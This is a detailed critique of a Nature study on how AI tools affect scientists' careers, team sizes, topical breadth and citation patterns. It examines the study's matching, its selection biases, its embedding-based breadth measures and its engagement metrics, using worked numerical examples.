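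One worrying explanation is that AI does work that used to go to beginners. Junior scientists spend much of their time on technical tasks, such as analysing data, that AI tools can take over most easily. Xu told Brown that few people in his audiences raise a hand when he asks whether AlphaFold would help their research, but 80 to 90% say yes when he offers them a junior PhD student instead. If an AI system could do that student's job, a professor with a tight budget might hire one fewer student. Beginners learn research by doing this work, so having fewer places for them could eventually lead to a shortage of experienced scientists.

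The data fit other explanations just as well. A project that analyses existing measurements needs fewer people than one that has to collect them, with or without AI. A clinical trial can have dozens of authors because many hospitals recruited patients, while two people can train a neural network on the resulting scans. The study includes no comparison of AI papers with other computational papers, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

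Team size also doesn't show how many beginners enter science. If a group uses AI to write three papers in the time it once took to write one, it could have two junior authors on each and still employ more of them than before. Testing whether AI is keeping newcomers out would require counting the people who publish for the first time each year and checking whether that number falls where AI use is high.

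The better odds of promotion also do not show whether AI makes it harder to start a scientific career. The career analysis included only people who had published in at least two different years, and it left out anyone who never got a junior position. AI could reduce the number of people who get junior positions while improving the prospects of those who do.

### Region, gender and ethnicity

The benefits also seem to be uneven. Hao and colleagues compared how often different groups of scientists dropped out, with and without AI.

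Scientists in Africa and South America were more likely to drop out than those in Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific. AI users in North America and Asia-Pacific had lower dropout rates than non-users, but the difference was far smaller in Africa and South America. The type of employer mattered less than the region. Dropout was lowest at educational institutions, and AI users had lower rates at every type of institution.

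Women dropped out more often than men, and the difference in dropout between AI users and non-users was smaller among women. Black and Hispanic scientists dropped out more often than White and "Asian or Pacific Islander" scientists. AI use was associated with lower dropout among White and Asian or Pacific Islander scientists, but this association was much weaker among Black scientists.

The regional results are the most reliable because they use the institutions listed on papers and cover 2.14 million scientists, or 94% of the careers. The results for gender and ethnicity depend on guesses from names. The authors could assign an ethnicity to 1.44 million scientists (63%) and a gender to only 502,336 (22%). If hard-to-classify names are more common in some countries than in others, the scientists who were assigned a gender may not represent women and men in science generally.

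Guessing from names also misclassifies some groups more often than others. Many Black Americans have the same surnames as White Americans, so a program that works from names will put some of them in the wrong group. The categories come from the United States and make less sense for a scientist in Lagos or São Paulo. The article the study cites for its method, by Jeffrey Lockhart and colleagues, is about this "unequal distribution of misrecognition". Random errors would mostly make real differences look smaller, but uneven errors like these could also create differences that don't exist.

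The authors call these findings preliminary and do not try to explain them. Scientists in poorer regions may have less access to computing power or large datasets, for example, and a lack of funding could push people out of science whether or not they use AI.

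## Does AI cause the career gains?

To test whether scientists who use AI would have done just as well without it, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never published an AI paper but had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years.

The two groups diverged from the third year onwards. By the tenth year, the scientists who had adopted AI were receiving 24.45% more citations a year than the others. The study also compared scientists who had published similar numbers of papers in their first three years. Among these, the AI adopters were publishing 9.61% more papers a year than the others by year ten.

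The matched comparison is the study's best evidence that AI helps careers, but it shows far smaller gains than the headline figures. In the raw data, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers (202% more) and receive 4.84 times as many citations (384% more). By a separate calculation, the matched gap is about a twentieth of the raw gap for papers and a sixteenth for citations. This comparison is rough because the raw figures cover every career stage and the matched figures cover only year ten, but it suggests that most of the raw gap comes from differences between the scientists who take up AI and those who don't.

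A gain of 9.61% would still matter to a scientist. Someone who would otherwise publish three papers a year would publish one extra paper about every three and a half years.

Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 9,837 scientists who started using AI in their fifth year. They report the same pattern but give no percentages. It is also unclear which years of each career they used to match this group. They give the first five years in the supplement's text but the first three in the figure caption. If they used only three, the adopters could have pulled ahead in the fourth year, before they had used AI.

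### What the matching leaves out

Matching removes only the differences that researchers match on, and Hao and colleagues describe matching only on early citations or early papers. Two doctoral students could have identical early records, with four papers each after three years, but differ in field, institution and funding. One might work at a large hospital with a new computing cluster and an archive of a million scans, while the other spends every summer collecting rock samples by hand. The first student is more likely to try AI, and will probably publish more over the next seven years with or without it.

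They may also differ in ambition. Learning a new method in the third year of a career takes effort, and people who make that effort may work harder at everything else too.

Another problem is that the adopters probably started their careers later on average, when research teams were larger and a typical scientist's name appeared on more papers. Matching on early records would account for part of this difference, but the authors don't mention matching scientists by the year their careers began.

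The comparison group is also oddly small. Each of its 1,926 non-adopters stands in for nearly six adopters, even though most of the 5.38 million scientists in the data never published an AI paper and should have provided several possible matches for each adopter. The paper doesn't explain how similar two records had to be to count as a match, or how it treated people who stopped publishing before year ten. If those people count as zeros, part of the gap may reflect who stayed in science.

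A subtler bias comes from requiring that scientists in the comparison group *never* used AI, which excludes someone who wrote an AI paper in year eight, for example. Prolific scientists have more chances to write a paper that uses AI, so they are more likely to be excluded. The scientists who remain are therefore less productive, on average, than a fair comparison group would be.

A hypothetical example gives a sense of how large this bias might be. Suppose scientists have identical early records, but after year three half of them publish one paper a year and half publish five, whether or not they have used AI. Each paper has a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, the share in the whole study. Scientists who adopted AI in year three then average three papers a year. By year ten, about 5% of the slower non-adopters and 23% of the faster ones have written an AI paper and left the comparison group.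 Those who remain average about 2.8 papers a year, so the adopters look 7.5% more productive although AI has had no effect. The real bias could be smaller or larger, but losing a fairly small share of the comparison group can produce much of a 9.61% gap.

Some errors could instead make AI's benefit look smaller than it is. The classifier probably missed AI use by some of the 1,926. If AI helps, these users would raise the comparison group's results.

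The matched comparison also provides little evidence about chatbots, because anyone with a tenth-year record in the data must have reached their third year by 2018, well before ChatGPT was released.

### One AI paper is enough

In the raw figures, a scientist who has ever published an AI paper counts as an adopter. Prolific scientists are therefore more likely to qualify, even if AI doesn't help them.

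The calculations here are separate from the study. Suppose again that every paper has a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, whoever writes it. The chance that a scientist with *n* papers has at least one AI paper is

1 − (1 − 0.0075)ⁿ

A scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an adopter, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance, even if the second were no more interested in AI.

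Now take 100 scientists with careers of the same length. Ninety of them write 5 papers each and ten write 50 each.

| Papers each | Scientists | Chance of at least one AI paper | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 31.4% | 3.1 |

Nearly half of the expected adopters come from the ten prolific scientists. Adopters average about 26.8 papers and everyone else about 8.3, so adopters publish about 3.2 times as much even though AI has no effect in this example.

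This example illustrates the bias but does not estimate its size in the study, and its result is close to the reported 3.02 only by coincidence. Real AI papers cluster among specialists in AI methods, which would weaken the effect, while a more unequal spread of papers across scientists would strengthen it.

Researchers have raised a similar objection to newer studies of language models. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of AI in academic publishing, discusses work that treats an author as adopting AI from the first paper that a detector flags as AI-written. Authors whose output is already rising are more likely to have a paper flagged, so an existing rise can look like an effect of AI. In simulations and placebo tests, researchers found similar gains even when the language models had no effect.

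That criticism concerns AI-assisted writing, which Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), among others, inferred from authors' texts. But Hao and colleagues also date adoption from a scientist's first AI paper, and their citation comparison did not match scientists on output. Someone whose output jumped in year three had more chances to publish a first AI paper that year, and would probably have collected more citations later even without AI.

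### Recent careers and the time to leadership

The matched comparison covers papers and citations but not promotion, so it does not check the figure of 1.37 years. That figure may also be inflated, because leaving out everyone who published after 2022 removes many long waits for promotion among recent entrants, who are more likely to use AI.

Another invented example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose all scientists are promoted at the same rate, the λ of 0.130 reported for those who did not use AI. The data can include waits of up to 32 years for people who started in 1990, but only up to 12 years for people who started in 2010. Among waits of more than a year, the average would be about 8.1 years for the 1990 group and 5.2 years for the 2010 group. If three quarters of the adopters but only a quarter of the non-adopters had started in 2010, and the rest in 1990, the adopters'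 average wait would be about 1.45 years shorter, which is slightly more than the whole reported gap.

Hao and colleagues fitted a curve to the waits instead of averaging them, but the set of waits was still incomplete. Changing the threshold for leaving science to two or four years doesn't solve this, because every version leaves out people active now.

Standard methods for analyzing waiting times avoid this problem by including people who are still waiting and treating their wait so far as a minimum. Comparing scientists who started in the same year would also help.

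The result also depends on when scientists published their first AI paper. In their methods section, Hao and colleagues sort careers by whether the scientist published AI papers, but they do not say that the first one had to come before the promotion. If later papers are included, someone who led a project in year five and first used AI in year fifteen would be classed as an adopter, and the early promotion would count in AI's favour. If only papers from the junior years are included, the comparison is biased against AI, because people who wait longer for promotion have more time to write an AI paper. The true gap could then be larger than 1.37 years.

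### How the results changed before publication

The first version of the preprint, from December 2024, used a larger set of papers, and some of its results differ a lot from those in *Nature*. The AI shares in the table and the preprint's ratio of 1.67 are calculated here from the reported numbers. The preprint gives that ratio as 67.37% more papers.

| | Preprint | *Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
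| AI papers | 1,068,694 | 310,957 |
| AI share of papers | 1.57% | 0.75% |
| Papers a year, adopters relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| Citations a year, adopters relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| Head start in leading a project | about 4 years | 1.37 years |
| Team size, AI papers relative to others | 1.50 fewer people | 1.33 fewer people |
| Topical ground covered by AI papers | 4.96% less | 4.63% less |
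| Citations among papers that cite the same work | 24.40% fewer for AI | 22.00% fewer for AI |

Every result kept its direction when the number of AI papers fell by 71%, and the figures for team size, range of topics and citations among later papers stayed close to their original values. The career figures changed much more. Adopters' extra output tripled, from 67% to 202%, while their head start in leading a project shrank by about two thirds.

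The difference in output has a *P* value below 0.001 in both versions, but with so many scientists in the data, even a trivial difference would. A low *P* value also does not rule out the possibility that the result depends on which papers are included and how AI is recognised, and the gap between 67% and 202% is far too large to be due to chance.

The checks in the article's supplement all start from the smaller set of papers, so any explanation of the changes is partly guesswork. Most of the lost papers seem to come from less selective publications. The total fell by 26.6 million, but the number of papers also in Web of Science fell by only 4.9 million.

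The number of AI papers fell by a larger proportion than the total number of papers. If both had fallen by the same proportion, about 650,000 AI papers would remain, more than twice as many as the article has. Either the lost papers included an unusually high share of AI papers, or the classifier became stricter, or both.

The one-paper rule does not explain why the output gap grew. With the preprint's AI share of 1.57%, the example of 100 scientists gives a ratio of about 3.4 instead of 3.2. The rule alone would have lowered the ratio slightly from the preprint to the published version, but the reported ratio rose. Perhaps the AI papers that remained came from better-funded or more prolific groups, but the published figures don't test this.

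A change in curve fitting may explain why the leadership result differs between the preprint and the article. The preprint fitted an exponential curve to the share of scientists promoted after each number of years, while the article fitted it to the share still waiting. If the waits for promotion really followed an exponential curve, both methods would give about the same λ. If the switch caused much of the change, then the waits do not follow that curve well, and the size of the head start depends on the fitting method. The set of papers also changed between the two versions, so it's hard to know how much the switch contributed.

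### Evidence from other studies

Hao and colleagues call their evidence that AI causes the career gains "consistently suggestive" rather than proof. They cite Jian Gao and Dashun Wang (2024), who studied publication records and also found signs that AI benefits individual scientists widely, but that gaps in AI education could leave some groups behind.

Two newer analyses support the citation advantage but don't establish its cause. In *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026), papers with at least one reference to AI work received more citations over five years than papers with none. The advantage peaks when a little over half of a paper's references are to AI work, according to a separate calculation from the reported coefficients. Papers that are mostly about AI may therefore gain less than papers that combine it with another subject.

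*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also reports that AI papers receive more citations and are 16.1 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth for new combinations of existing knowledge. These combinations might explain some of the extra citations, since a paper that joins two subjects can attract readers from both. But a geology paper that uses a neural network joins two distant subjects almost by definition, so it could rank highly without a new idea about geology.

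Matching has produced larger estimates for language models. Filimonovic and colleagues (2025, summarised in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*) compared matched authors in the social and behavioural sciences. Those who adopted language models published 15% more in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. But the researchers inferred AI use from signs in the authors' writing, and the two groups may still have differed in ways the matching missed.

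The cleanest test would be to give AI tools to some young scientists by lottery and follow everyone's careers for a decade. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much shorter experiment, which randomly assigned papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in the first half of 2024 to two groups. For 15,542 papers, the authors received an email with a link to feedback from a language model, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. For another 15,478 papers, the authors received nothing.

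Over the next month, the papers with feedback had 12.55% more revisions than the others. That is only 0.005 extra revisions per paper, or one for every 200 papers, because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. The estimate includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who used the feedback was probably larger. But some authors may have revised just because the email reminded them of the paper.

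Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the intervention changed what authors did. But revising a paper is very different from publishing one or getting promoted, and one email is a much weaker intervention than years of using AI in research. So the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the career gains in the *Nature* study.

It does bear on who benefits. Revisions rose by 18.9% among authors at an earlier stage of their careers, and by 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect among more senior authors or for papers with an author in an English-speaking country. (A clear effect in one group and none in another does not prove that the two groups differ.)

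This does not contradict the smaller career benefits that Hao and colleagues found in Africa and South America. Everyone in the experiment's treatment group got the same feedback for free, while access to the AI tools in the *Nature* study may have been unequal. The two studies also measured very different outcomes (revisions and dropout).

Researchers can also use AlphaFold to reduce the selection problem, without having to compare scientists who chose AI with scientists who did not. AlphaFold's makers released predicted structures for a huge number of proteins within a short time. Scientists had already determined some of these structures in the laboratory, so researchers can compare how work on those proteins and work on the rest changed after the release.

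Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. They found no such shift so far in early-stage drug development. Scientists also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and they seem to use the predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them.

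This is better evidence of an effect than a comparison of users with non-users, but the effect is on what scientists study. A relative increase of 15 to 40% could come entirely from scientists who switched proteins without publishing more papers.

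## How much narrower is AI research, and how was that measured?

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers in general cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers, although AlphaFold's predictions seem to have broadened what biologists study. They placed every paper in a space of subjects, drew equal samples of AI and non-AI papers from each discipline, and measured how far each sample spread from its centre. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers.

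### From an abstract to a position

Each paper's position is its embedding from SPECTER 2.0, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built. The model splits the paper's title and abstract into tokens and adds a marker in front of them. Each token, including the marker, starts as a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then adjust each list based on the others, so the list for "cell" ends up different in a paper about batteries than in one about blood. The marker's list after the last layer is the paper's embedding.

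To train it on citations, the developers gave the model papers in threes: a paper *a*, a paper *b* that *a* cites, and a paper *c* that *a* does not cite. The error for each trio was

max(0, d(*a*, *b*) − d(*a*, *c*) + *m*)

where d is the straight-line distance and *m* is a fixed margin. If *m* is 1, the cited paper is 5 away and the other is 5.5 away, the error is 0.5. Training then changes the model's internal settings to bring *b* closer to *a* or move *c* away. The error reaches zero once the cited paper is closer by at least the margin.

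The model uses citations only during this training. Once trained, it places each paper from its title and abstract alone, so two papers with similar abstracts get similar positions even if their authors have never heard of one another.

### Knowledge extent

The study's main measure of breadth is knowledge extent, the distance from the centre of a set of papers to the farthest paper in it. For *n* papers with embeddings **p**[1] to **p**[*n*], the centre is their average:

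**c** = (**p**[1] + **p**[2] + … + **p**[*n*]) / *n*

The extent is then

KE = max ‖**p**[*i*] − **c**‖

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance and "max" picks the largest of the *n* distances.

An invented example with two numbers per paper, instead of 768, shows how this works.

| Positions of the papers | Centre | Knowledge extent |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (2,0), (0,2), (2,2) | (1,1) | 1.41 |
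| The same four, plus one at (6,1) | (2,1) | 4 |
| Four at (1,1), plus one at (6,1) | (2,1) | 4 |

The first four papers form a square, and each is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. A fifth paper at (6,1) moves the centre to the right and is 4 from the new centre, so the extent nearly triples. In the last row, the original four papers are all at the same point, as if they addressed the same problem. The extent is still 4 because it depends only on the farthest paper's distance from the centre.

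Extent also tends to grow with the number of papers, since a larger set is more likely to include one far from the rest. Non-AI papers outnumber AI papers by about 130 to 1, so comparing the full sets would make AI research look narrower even if both were equally varied. Hao and colleagues avoided this by using samples of equal size. They took the idea from Staša Milojević's 2015 measure, cognitive extent, which counts the different phrases in a fixed number of papers.

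### The difference between AI papers and other papers

In each discipline, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 non-AI papers at random and calculated the extent of each sample. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians. The median extent was 4.63% lower for AI papers across the six disciplines, and lower in every discipline.

The researchers also divided the disciplines into more than 200 subfields and found that AI papers had a smaller extent in more than 70% of them. The gap in medicine, for example, could have come entirely from AI papers clustering in medical imaging, but a gap within most subfields suggests that AI papers are also closer together on a finer scale. The University of Chicago's claim that the contraction appears in "the vast majority" of subfields is a little strong, since up to three in ten did not show it.

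The subfield result also has a problem with sample size. The study has 310,957 AI papers, an average of about 1,200 per subfield if there are 252 subfields and each paper belongs to one. Many subfields must have far fewer than 1,000. The study doesn't explain how papers were sampled from these. If the same paper could appear more than once in a sample, the AI samples would have contained fewer different papers than the non-AI samples, and would have looked narrower for that reason alone.

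### How much the samples overlap

The calculations under this heading use the study's published test statistics to work out how clearly the two groups differ, but they are not part of the study.

Hao and colleagues used a median test, which pools the 2,000 extents from a discipline (1,000 from AI samples and 1,000 from non-AI samples), finds the overall median, and counts how many values from each group lie above it. If AI made no difference, about 500 from each group would lie above the median. The lowest test statistic among the six disciplines is 84.05, which, with the usual correction for small counts, corresponds to 397 AI samples and 603 non-AI samples above the median.

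In the discipline with the weakest result, about four in ten AI samples were broader than the overall median. If the extents in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen AI sample would be narrower than a randomly chosen non-AI sample about 64% of the time. More sampling would not remove the difference, but a single sample of 1,000 papers would often show the opposite.

The *P* values, all below 0.001, are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on how many samples the researchers chose to draw. If each group had 100 samples, with 40 above the median in one group and 60 in the other, *P* would be about 0.007. Repeated sampling also reuses the same papers instead of adding evidence from new ones. With six million picks from 310,957 AI papers, each paper came up roughly ten to twenty times, depending on how many disciplines it belongs to.

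### Other reasons for a gap

AI papers could have a smaller extent without covering fewer subjects. An abstract describes methods as well as subjects, and SPECTER 2.0 turns both into one position. A paper on tumours and a paper on earthquakes might both describe a convolutional neural network and its accuracy on test images. Their shared vocabulary probably brings them closer together than a tumour paper and an earthquake paper that use unrelated methods.

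Any group of papers chosen for a common method might look narrow. This could be tested by measuring whether the extent of papers that all use another method, such as mass spectrometry, also falls below the average. Hao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for citations, using nanotechnology, but they do not report one for extent, so it is hard to know how much of the 4.63% reflects what AI papers are about and how much reflects how they are written.

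Publication dates could also explain part of the difference. Most AI papers are recent, while the non-AI papers are spread more evenly over 45 years, and the authors describe no step that matches the samples by year. A sample that mixes medical research from 1985 and 2020 will probably cover more subjects than one that comes mostly from the last decade. Dates can't be the whole explanation, because AI papers also had a smaller extent when both groups came only from 2023 onwards.

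A third possibility is that a few odd records make the non-AI samples look broader than they are. A paper on medieval pottery that OpenAlex wrongly labels as geology could easily be the farthest of 1,000. If one paper in 500 had such an error, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one about 86% of the time. This is less likely to affect the AI group, because the classifier accepts only papers whose text resembles AI research. A garbled abstract or a conference notice would rarely pass, but it could still enter the non-AI group.

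Errors could also widen the AI group, because a purely technical paper from an AI journal or conference could lie far from the other AI papers in medicine or geology.

### Knowledge entropy

A second measure, knowledge entropy, is less sensitive to a single paper. Entropy measures how evenly a set of items is spread over categories. Hao and colleagues give no formula for their version and do not explain how they divided the papers into categories. They recalculated it after simplifying the embeddings, so it evidently depends on the papers' positions. The standard formula is

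H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ)

where *p*₁ is the share of papers in the first category, and so on for all *k* categories. The result is in bits.

Suppose 1,000 papers fall into four topics. If each topic has 250 papers, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest value possible with four topics. If one topic has 700 papers and the others have 100 each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits, although scientists are still studying all four.

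Median entropy was lower for AI papers in all six disciplines, but the study gives no percentage for the difference. The weakest test statistic, 79.20, corresponds to 400 AI samples and 600 non-AI samples above the overall median, using the same calculation as for extent. The AI and non-AI samples therefore overlap about as much in entropy as they do in extent.

This result strengthens the finding, because a single stray paper has little effect on entropy. In the example with four equal topics, moving one paper into a remote fifth topic would raise the entropy only from 2 bits to about 2.01, but could double the knowledge extent. If a few mislabelled non-AI papers alone caused the gap in extent, the gap in entropy should be close to zero.

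Entropy, in its standard form, does not depend on how far apart the categories are, so a thousand papers split evenly between two kinds of leukaemia have the same entropy as a thousand split evenly between leukaemia and volcanoes. Extent would distinguish these two cases, so the measures work better together than alone. Neither corrects for shared vocabulary, which could make AI papers look both more concentrated and less spread out.

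The article also includes a map of 10,000 papers, half of them AI papers, in which the AI papers form tighter groups. The researchers made it with t-SNE, a method that flattens many dimensions into two while trying to keep close neighbours together. Because t-SNE can distort longer distances, the map is only an illustration, and the researchers calculated the extents in the original space.

### Checks on the result

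AI papers also had lower extent and entropy when Hao and colleagues used only papers in Web of Science, so badly kept records are less likely to explain the gap.

The researchers also checked whether the number of dimensions affected the results, because most pairs of points may end up about equally far apart when every position has hundreds of coordinates. They used principal component analysis to condense the 768 coordinates into 135 that preserve 90% of the variation, and both results kept their direction. They also measured distances between 3,000 random pairs of papers with 86, 135 and 197 coordinates. In each case, the distances correlated above 0.95 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match.

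They then replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle θ between two embeddings as seen from the origin:

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

The points (1,1) and (3,3) are 2.83 apart in a straight line, but their cosine distance is 0 because they lie in the same direction. Extent measured with cosine distance was again smaller for AI papers. This is a fairly mild test, since the two distances rank pairs almost identically when the embeddings have similar lengths, and the authors note that the two are highly correlated.

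The most informative check tested whether AI papers look narrow only because they cluster in certain kinds of topic, such as those with plenty of data. The researchers sorted topics into ten tiers by how often their papers mention data, then compared AI and non-AI papers within each tier. They repeated this with tiers based on funding and on each topic's earlier impact, measured by the citations and disruption scores of its non-AI papers. AI papers had a smaller extent than non-AI papers in every tier.

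This makes it unlikely that a difference between topics in data, funding or earlier impact explains the whole gap. But the tiers are broad. The study uses 1,883 topics, so tiers of equal size would each contain nearly 190, and AI papers could still crowd into twenty of those while other papers spread over all 190. The researchers also describe controlling for one factor at a time, so a combination of factors could matter more than any one alone.

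All these checks use positions from SPECTER 2.0, so none of them would reveal a bias in how the model places AI papers. Repeating the analysis with a different embedding model would be a harder test. It would also help to measure extent by the average distance from the centre, or by the distance that 95% of papers fall within, instead of by the distance to the farthest paper.

### Radius, diameter and volume

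The study calls knowledge extent a "diameter", but the formula measures the distance from the centre to the edge, which is a radius. A diameter would be the greatest distance between any two papers. In the example with five papers, the extent is 4 and the greatest distance between two papers is about 6.08.

The abstract uses a more misleading term, "volume". It states that AI research shrinks the "collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63%, and the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* also uses the word. Volume shrinks much faster than radius. If every direction shrinks by 4.63%, the volume in *D* dimensions falls to 0.9537ᴰ of what it was. The table shows, by a separate calculation, how much the volume would shrink.

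| Dimensions | Loss of volume if the radius is 4.63% smaller |
|---|---|
| 2 (area) | 9.0% |
| 3 | 13.3% |
| 135 | 99.8% |
| 768 | More than 99.9999999999% |

The median distance from the centre of a sample to its farthest paper is 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The last two rows do not describe science, because papers do not fill a ball in 768 dimensions and a single distance does not determine the volume they occupy.

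### Whether a larger extent is better

A smaller extent would matter more if subfields with a larger extent did better science. Hao and colleagues compared the extent of 252 subfields with their average citations and disruption scores in each era. Almost all the correlations were close to zero, between −0.1 and 0.1.

They conclude that diversity does not hold a subfield back and probably gives scientists more chances to advance. The data support the first claim, at least for these two measures, but not the second, because a correlation near zero is equally good evidence that broader subfields do no better. The case for breadth has to rest on benefits that averages within a subfield are unlikely to capture, such as work on a neglected problem that turns out to matter thirty years later.

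## Do the papers that build on AI research engage less with one another?

Hao and colleagues checked whether the papers that cite a given paper also cite each other. They found 22% less of this among papers citing AI research than among papers citing other research. They conclude that AI research draws scientists to popular topics, where they work on similar problems but build less on each other's results.

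### Follow-on engagement

Suppose *n* papers cite the same original paper. Each of them can cite only papers that came out earlier, so every pair allows one citation, from the later paper to the earlier one. That makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible citations. If the papers actually made *k* of them, follow-on engagement is

EG = 2*k* / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Ten papers that cite the same original paper could make 45 citations among themselves. If they made 9, engagement would be 20%. Engagement 22% lower would be 15.6%, or about 7 citations.

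The comparison covers 23.3 million original papers. In all six disciplines, papers that build on AI research engaged less with one another. Engagement was also lower when the researchers used only papers in Web of Science, and when they used only papers from 2023 onwards.

Hao and colleagues describe the result as a star, with the original paper in the middle and later papers that each connect to it but rarely to one another. They argue that in an emerging field, the later papers would respond to each other and form a dense network.

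Hao and colleagues report in their supplement that AI papers receive more citations from non-AI papers than from other AI papers. Much of the missing engagement is therefore between papers that build on AI research but don't use AI themselves.

### The effect of family size

A paper family is a paper and the papers that cite it. Larger families tend to have lower engagement because the number of possible citations grows much faster than the number of papers, while reference lists stay about the same length.

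The table gives a separate calculation of how strong this effect can be. It assumes that each citing paper makes 0.9 citations to others in its family, whatever the family's size.

| Citing papers | Citations among them | Possible citations | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 20.0% |
| 13 | 11.7 | 78 | 15.0% |
| 20 | 18 | 190 | 9.5% |

An increase from 10 citing papers to 13 lowers engagement by a quarter, which is more than the gap the study reports. AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers on average, so the group of papers citing each one is probably larger. The study doesn't describe any adjustment for this difference in size.

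The real effect is probably weaker than in the table, because a paper in a larger family has more related papers to cite. The typical AI paper's citation advantage is also much smaller than the average. But family size could still account for a good part of the 22%. Comparing only families with the same number of citing papers would show how much.

### Wider families

Hao and colleagues found that the family of an AI paper covers 3.46% more ground than the family of a non-AI paper and widens faster as citations accumulate. This is the reverse of what one might expect if the later papers really crowded around the original. The researchers conclude that the narrowing of AI research does not come from a limit on what scientists can derive from a single AI paper.

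This result does account for family size, because the researchers compared families after the same number of citations. The statistical support is weaker than for engagement. The difference met a loose threshold (*P* ≤ 0.1) in 30 of 32 comparisons.

The researchers measured a family's breadth as the distance from the original paper to the farthest paper that cites it, whereas knowledge extent is measured from the centre of a group. Breadth therefore depends on the original paper's position. If four citing papers are at (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2), the breadth is 1.41 with the original at (1,1) but 3.16 with the original at (3,1). The abstract of an AI paper usually combines a scientific subject with a computing method, which may place it a little apart from the non-AI papers that cite it. This could account for some of the 3.46%.

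Both results could also arise because many AI papers offer a method that other fields can use. For example, a virologist and a plant scientist may both cite AlphaFold for the structure of a protein but have little reason to cite each other. The family is then wide, and engagement within it is low, because its members come from distant subjects.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that papers in the same field cite each other in 40% of the possible cases and papers in different fields never do. Ten citing papers from one field would make 18 of 45 possible citations, so engagement would be 40%. If five came from one field and five from another, they would make only 8, and engagement would fall to about 18% even though no scientist had ignored relevant work.

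*How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers rated how deeply articles engage with each work they cite on a five-level scale. Of roughly 35,000 citations, 64.1% were at the lowest level and 2.4% at the top two. Authors tended to engage more deeply with work from their own discipline. They used work from other disciplines more often to support a claim or supply a definition. This is consistent with scientists borrowing a tool from another field without joining its debates, but the researchers did not test whether papers that borrow the same tool cite each other.

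The methods explanation accounts for both results better than the explanation that many citing papers work on the same problem, since those papers should stay close to the original paper. The second explanation could still be right, because a family's breadth depends on its farthest member, so nine papers on the same problem and one from a distant field would also look wide. Measuring engagement only between citing papers from the same subfield would help separate the two explanations, but the study reports no such analysis.

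### What low engagement meant in earlier work

Hao and colleagues built their measure on "Ambiguity and Engagement", an article that Evans published with Peter McMahan in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2018. It examined whether papers with ambiguous wording lead later scholars to engage more with one another.

In *increased word ambiguity in abstracts was associated with slightly lower modularity*, a set of notes on the article, Chan (2021) describes how McMahan and Evans used thesauri to estimate how many meanings each word in about 1.1 million abstracts could have in its context. They then calculated the modularity of the network of papers citing each article. They treated high modularity, where a network splits cleanly into groups with many links inside them and few between them, as a sign of low engagement.

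Low engagement in the 2018 article therefore meant that a literature was divided into separate camps. In the *Nature* study, it means that citing papers make a small share of the possible citations to one another. Suppose that ten papers form two groups of five, with one citation between every pair in the same group and none between the groups. They make 20 of 45 possible citations, or 44%, which would count as high engagement in the new study, but they are badly divided by the older measure. If the same 20 citations were spread evenly over all ten papers, the share would still be 44%, without any division.

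McMahan and Evans found that papers with more ambiguous abstracts had slightly less divided literatures around them. According to Chan, this association was about a tenth as strong as the associations between division and either the number of disciplines or the modularity of the subject as a whole. If differences between disciplines matter that much more than a paper's wording, they could easily affect the 22% gap too.

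The link with ambiguity also makes it harder to treat low engagement as a fault. In *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language*, Sterner (2022) traces a dispute over how much of the human genome is "junk" to confusion between two meanings of "function" in genetics. The word can mean that natural selection favoured a piece of DNA for what it does, or only that the DNA contributes to some capacity of the organism. Papers in such a dispute have to cite each other, so their engagement is high partly because the original claim was unclear.

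Many AI papers report something much less open to interpretation, such as a program's accuracy on a known set of images. Scientists can use the program without arguing over what the paper meant. Low engagement could therefore reflect clarity in some cases and isolation in others. Sterner argues that ambiguity can help or harm science, depending on the context, and the same is probably true of the engagement it produces.

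### A few papers receive most of the citations

Hao and colleagues offer the distribution of citations as further evidence that attention is concentrated on a few AI papers. The top 22.20% of AI papers receive 80% of the citations, and the top 54.14% receive 95%.

The article doesn't give these shares for non-AI papers, so the comparison rests on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. Take the average difference in citations between two papers picked at random, and divide it by twice the average number of citations. For *n* papers with *x*₁ to *x*ₙ citations and an average of *x̄*,

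G = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of papers. Four papers that share 20 citations could have these values:

| Citations to the four papers | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 16 | 0.575 |
| 0, 0, 0, 20 | 0.75 |

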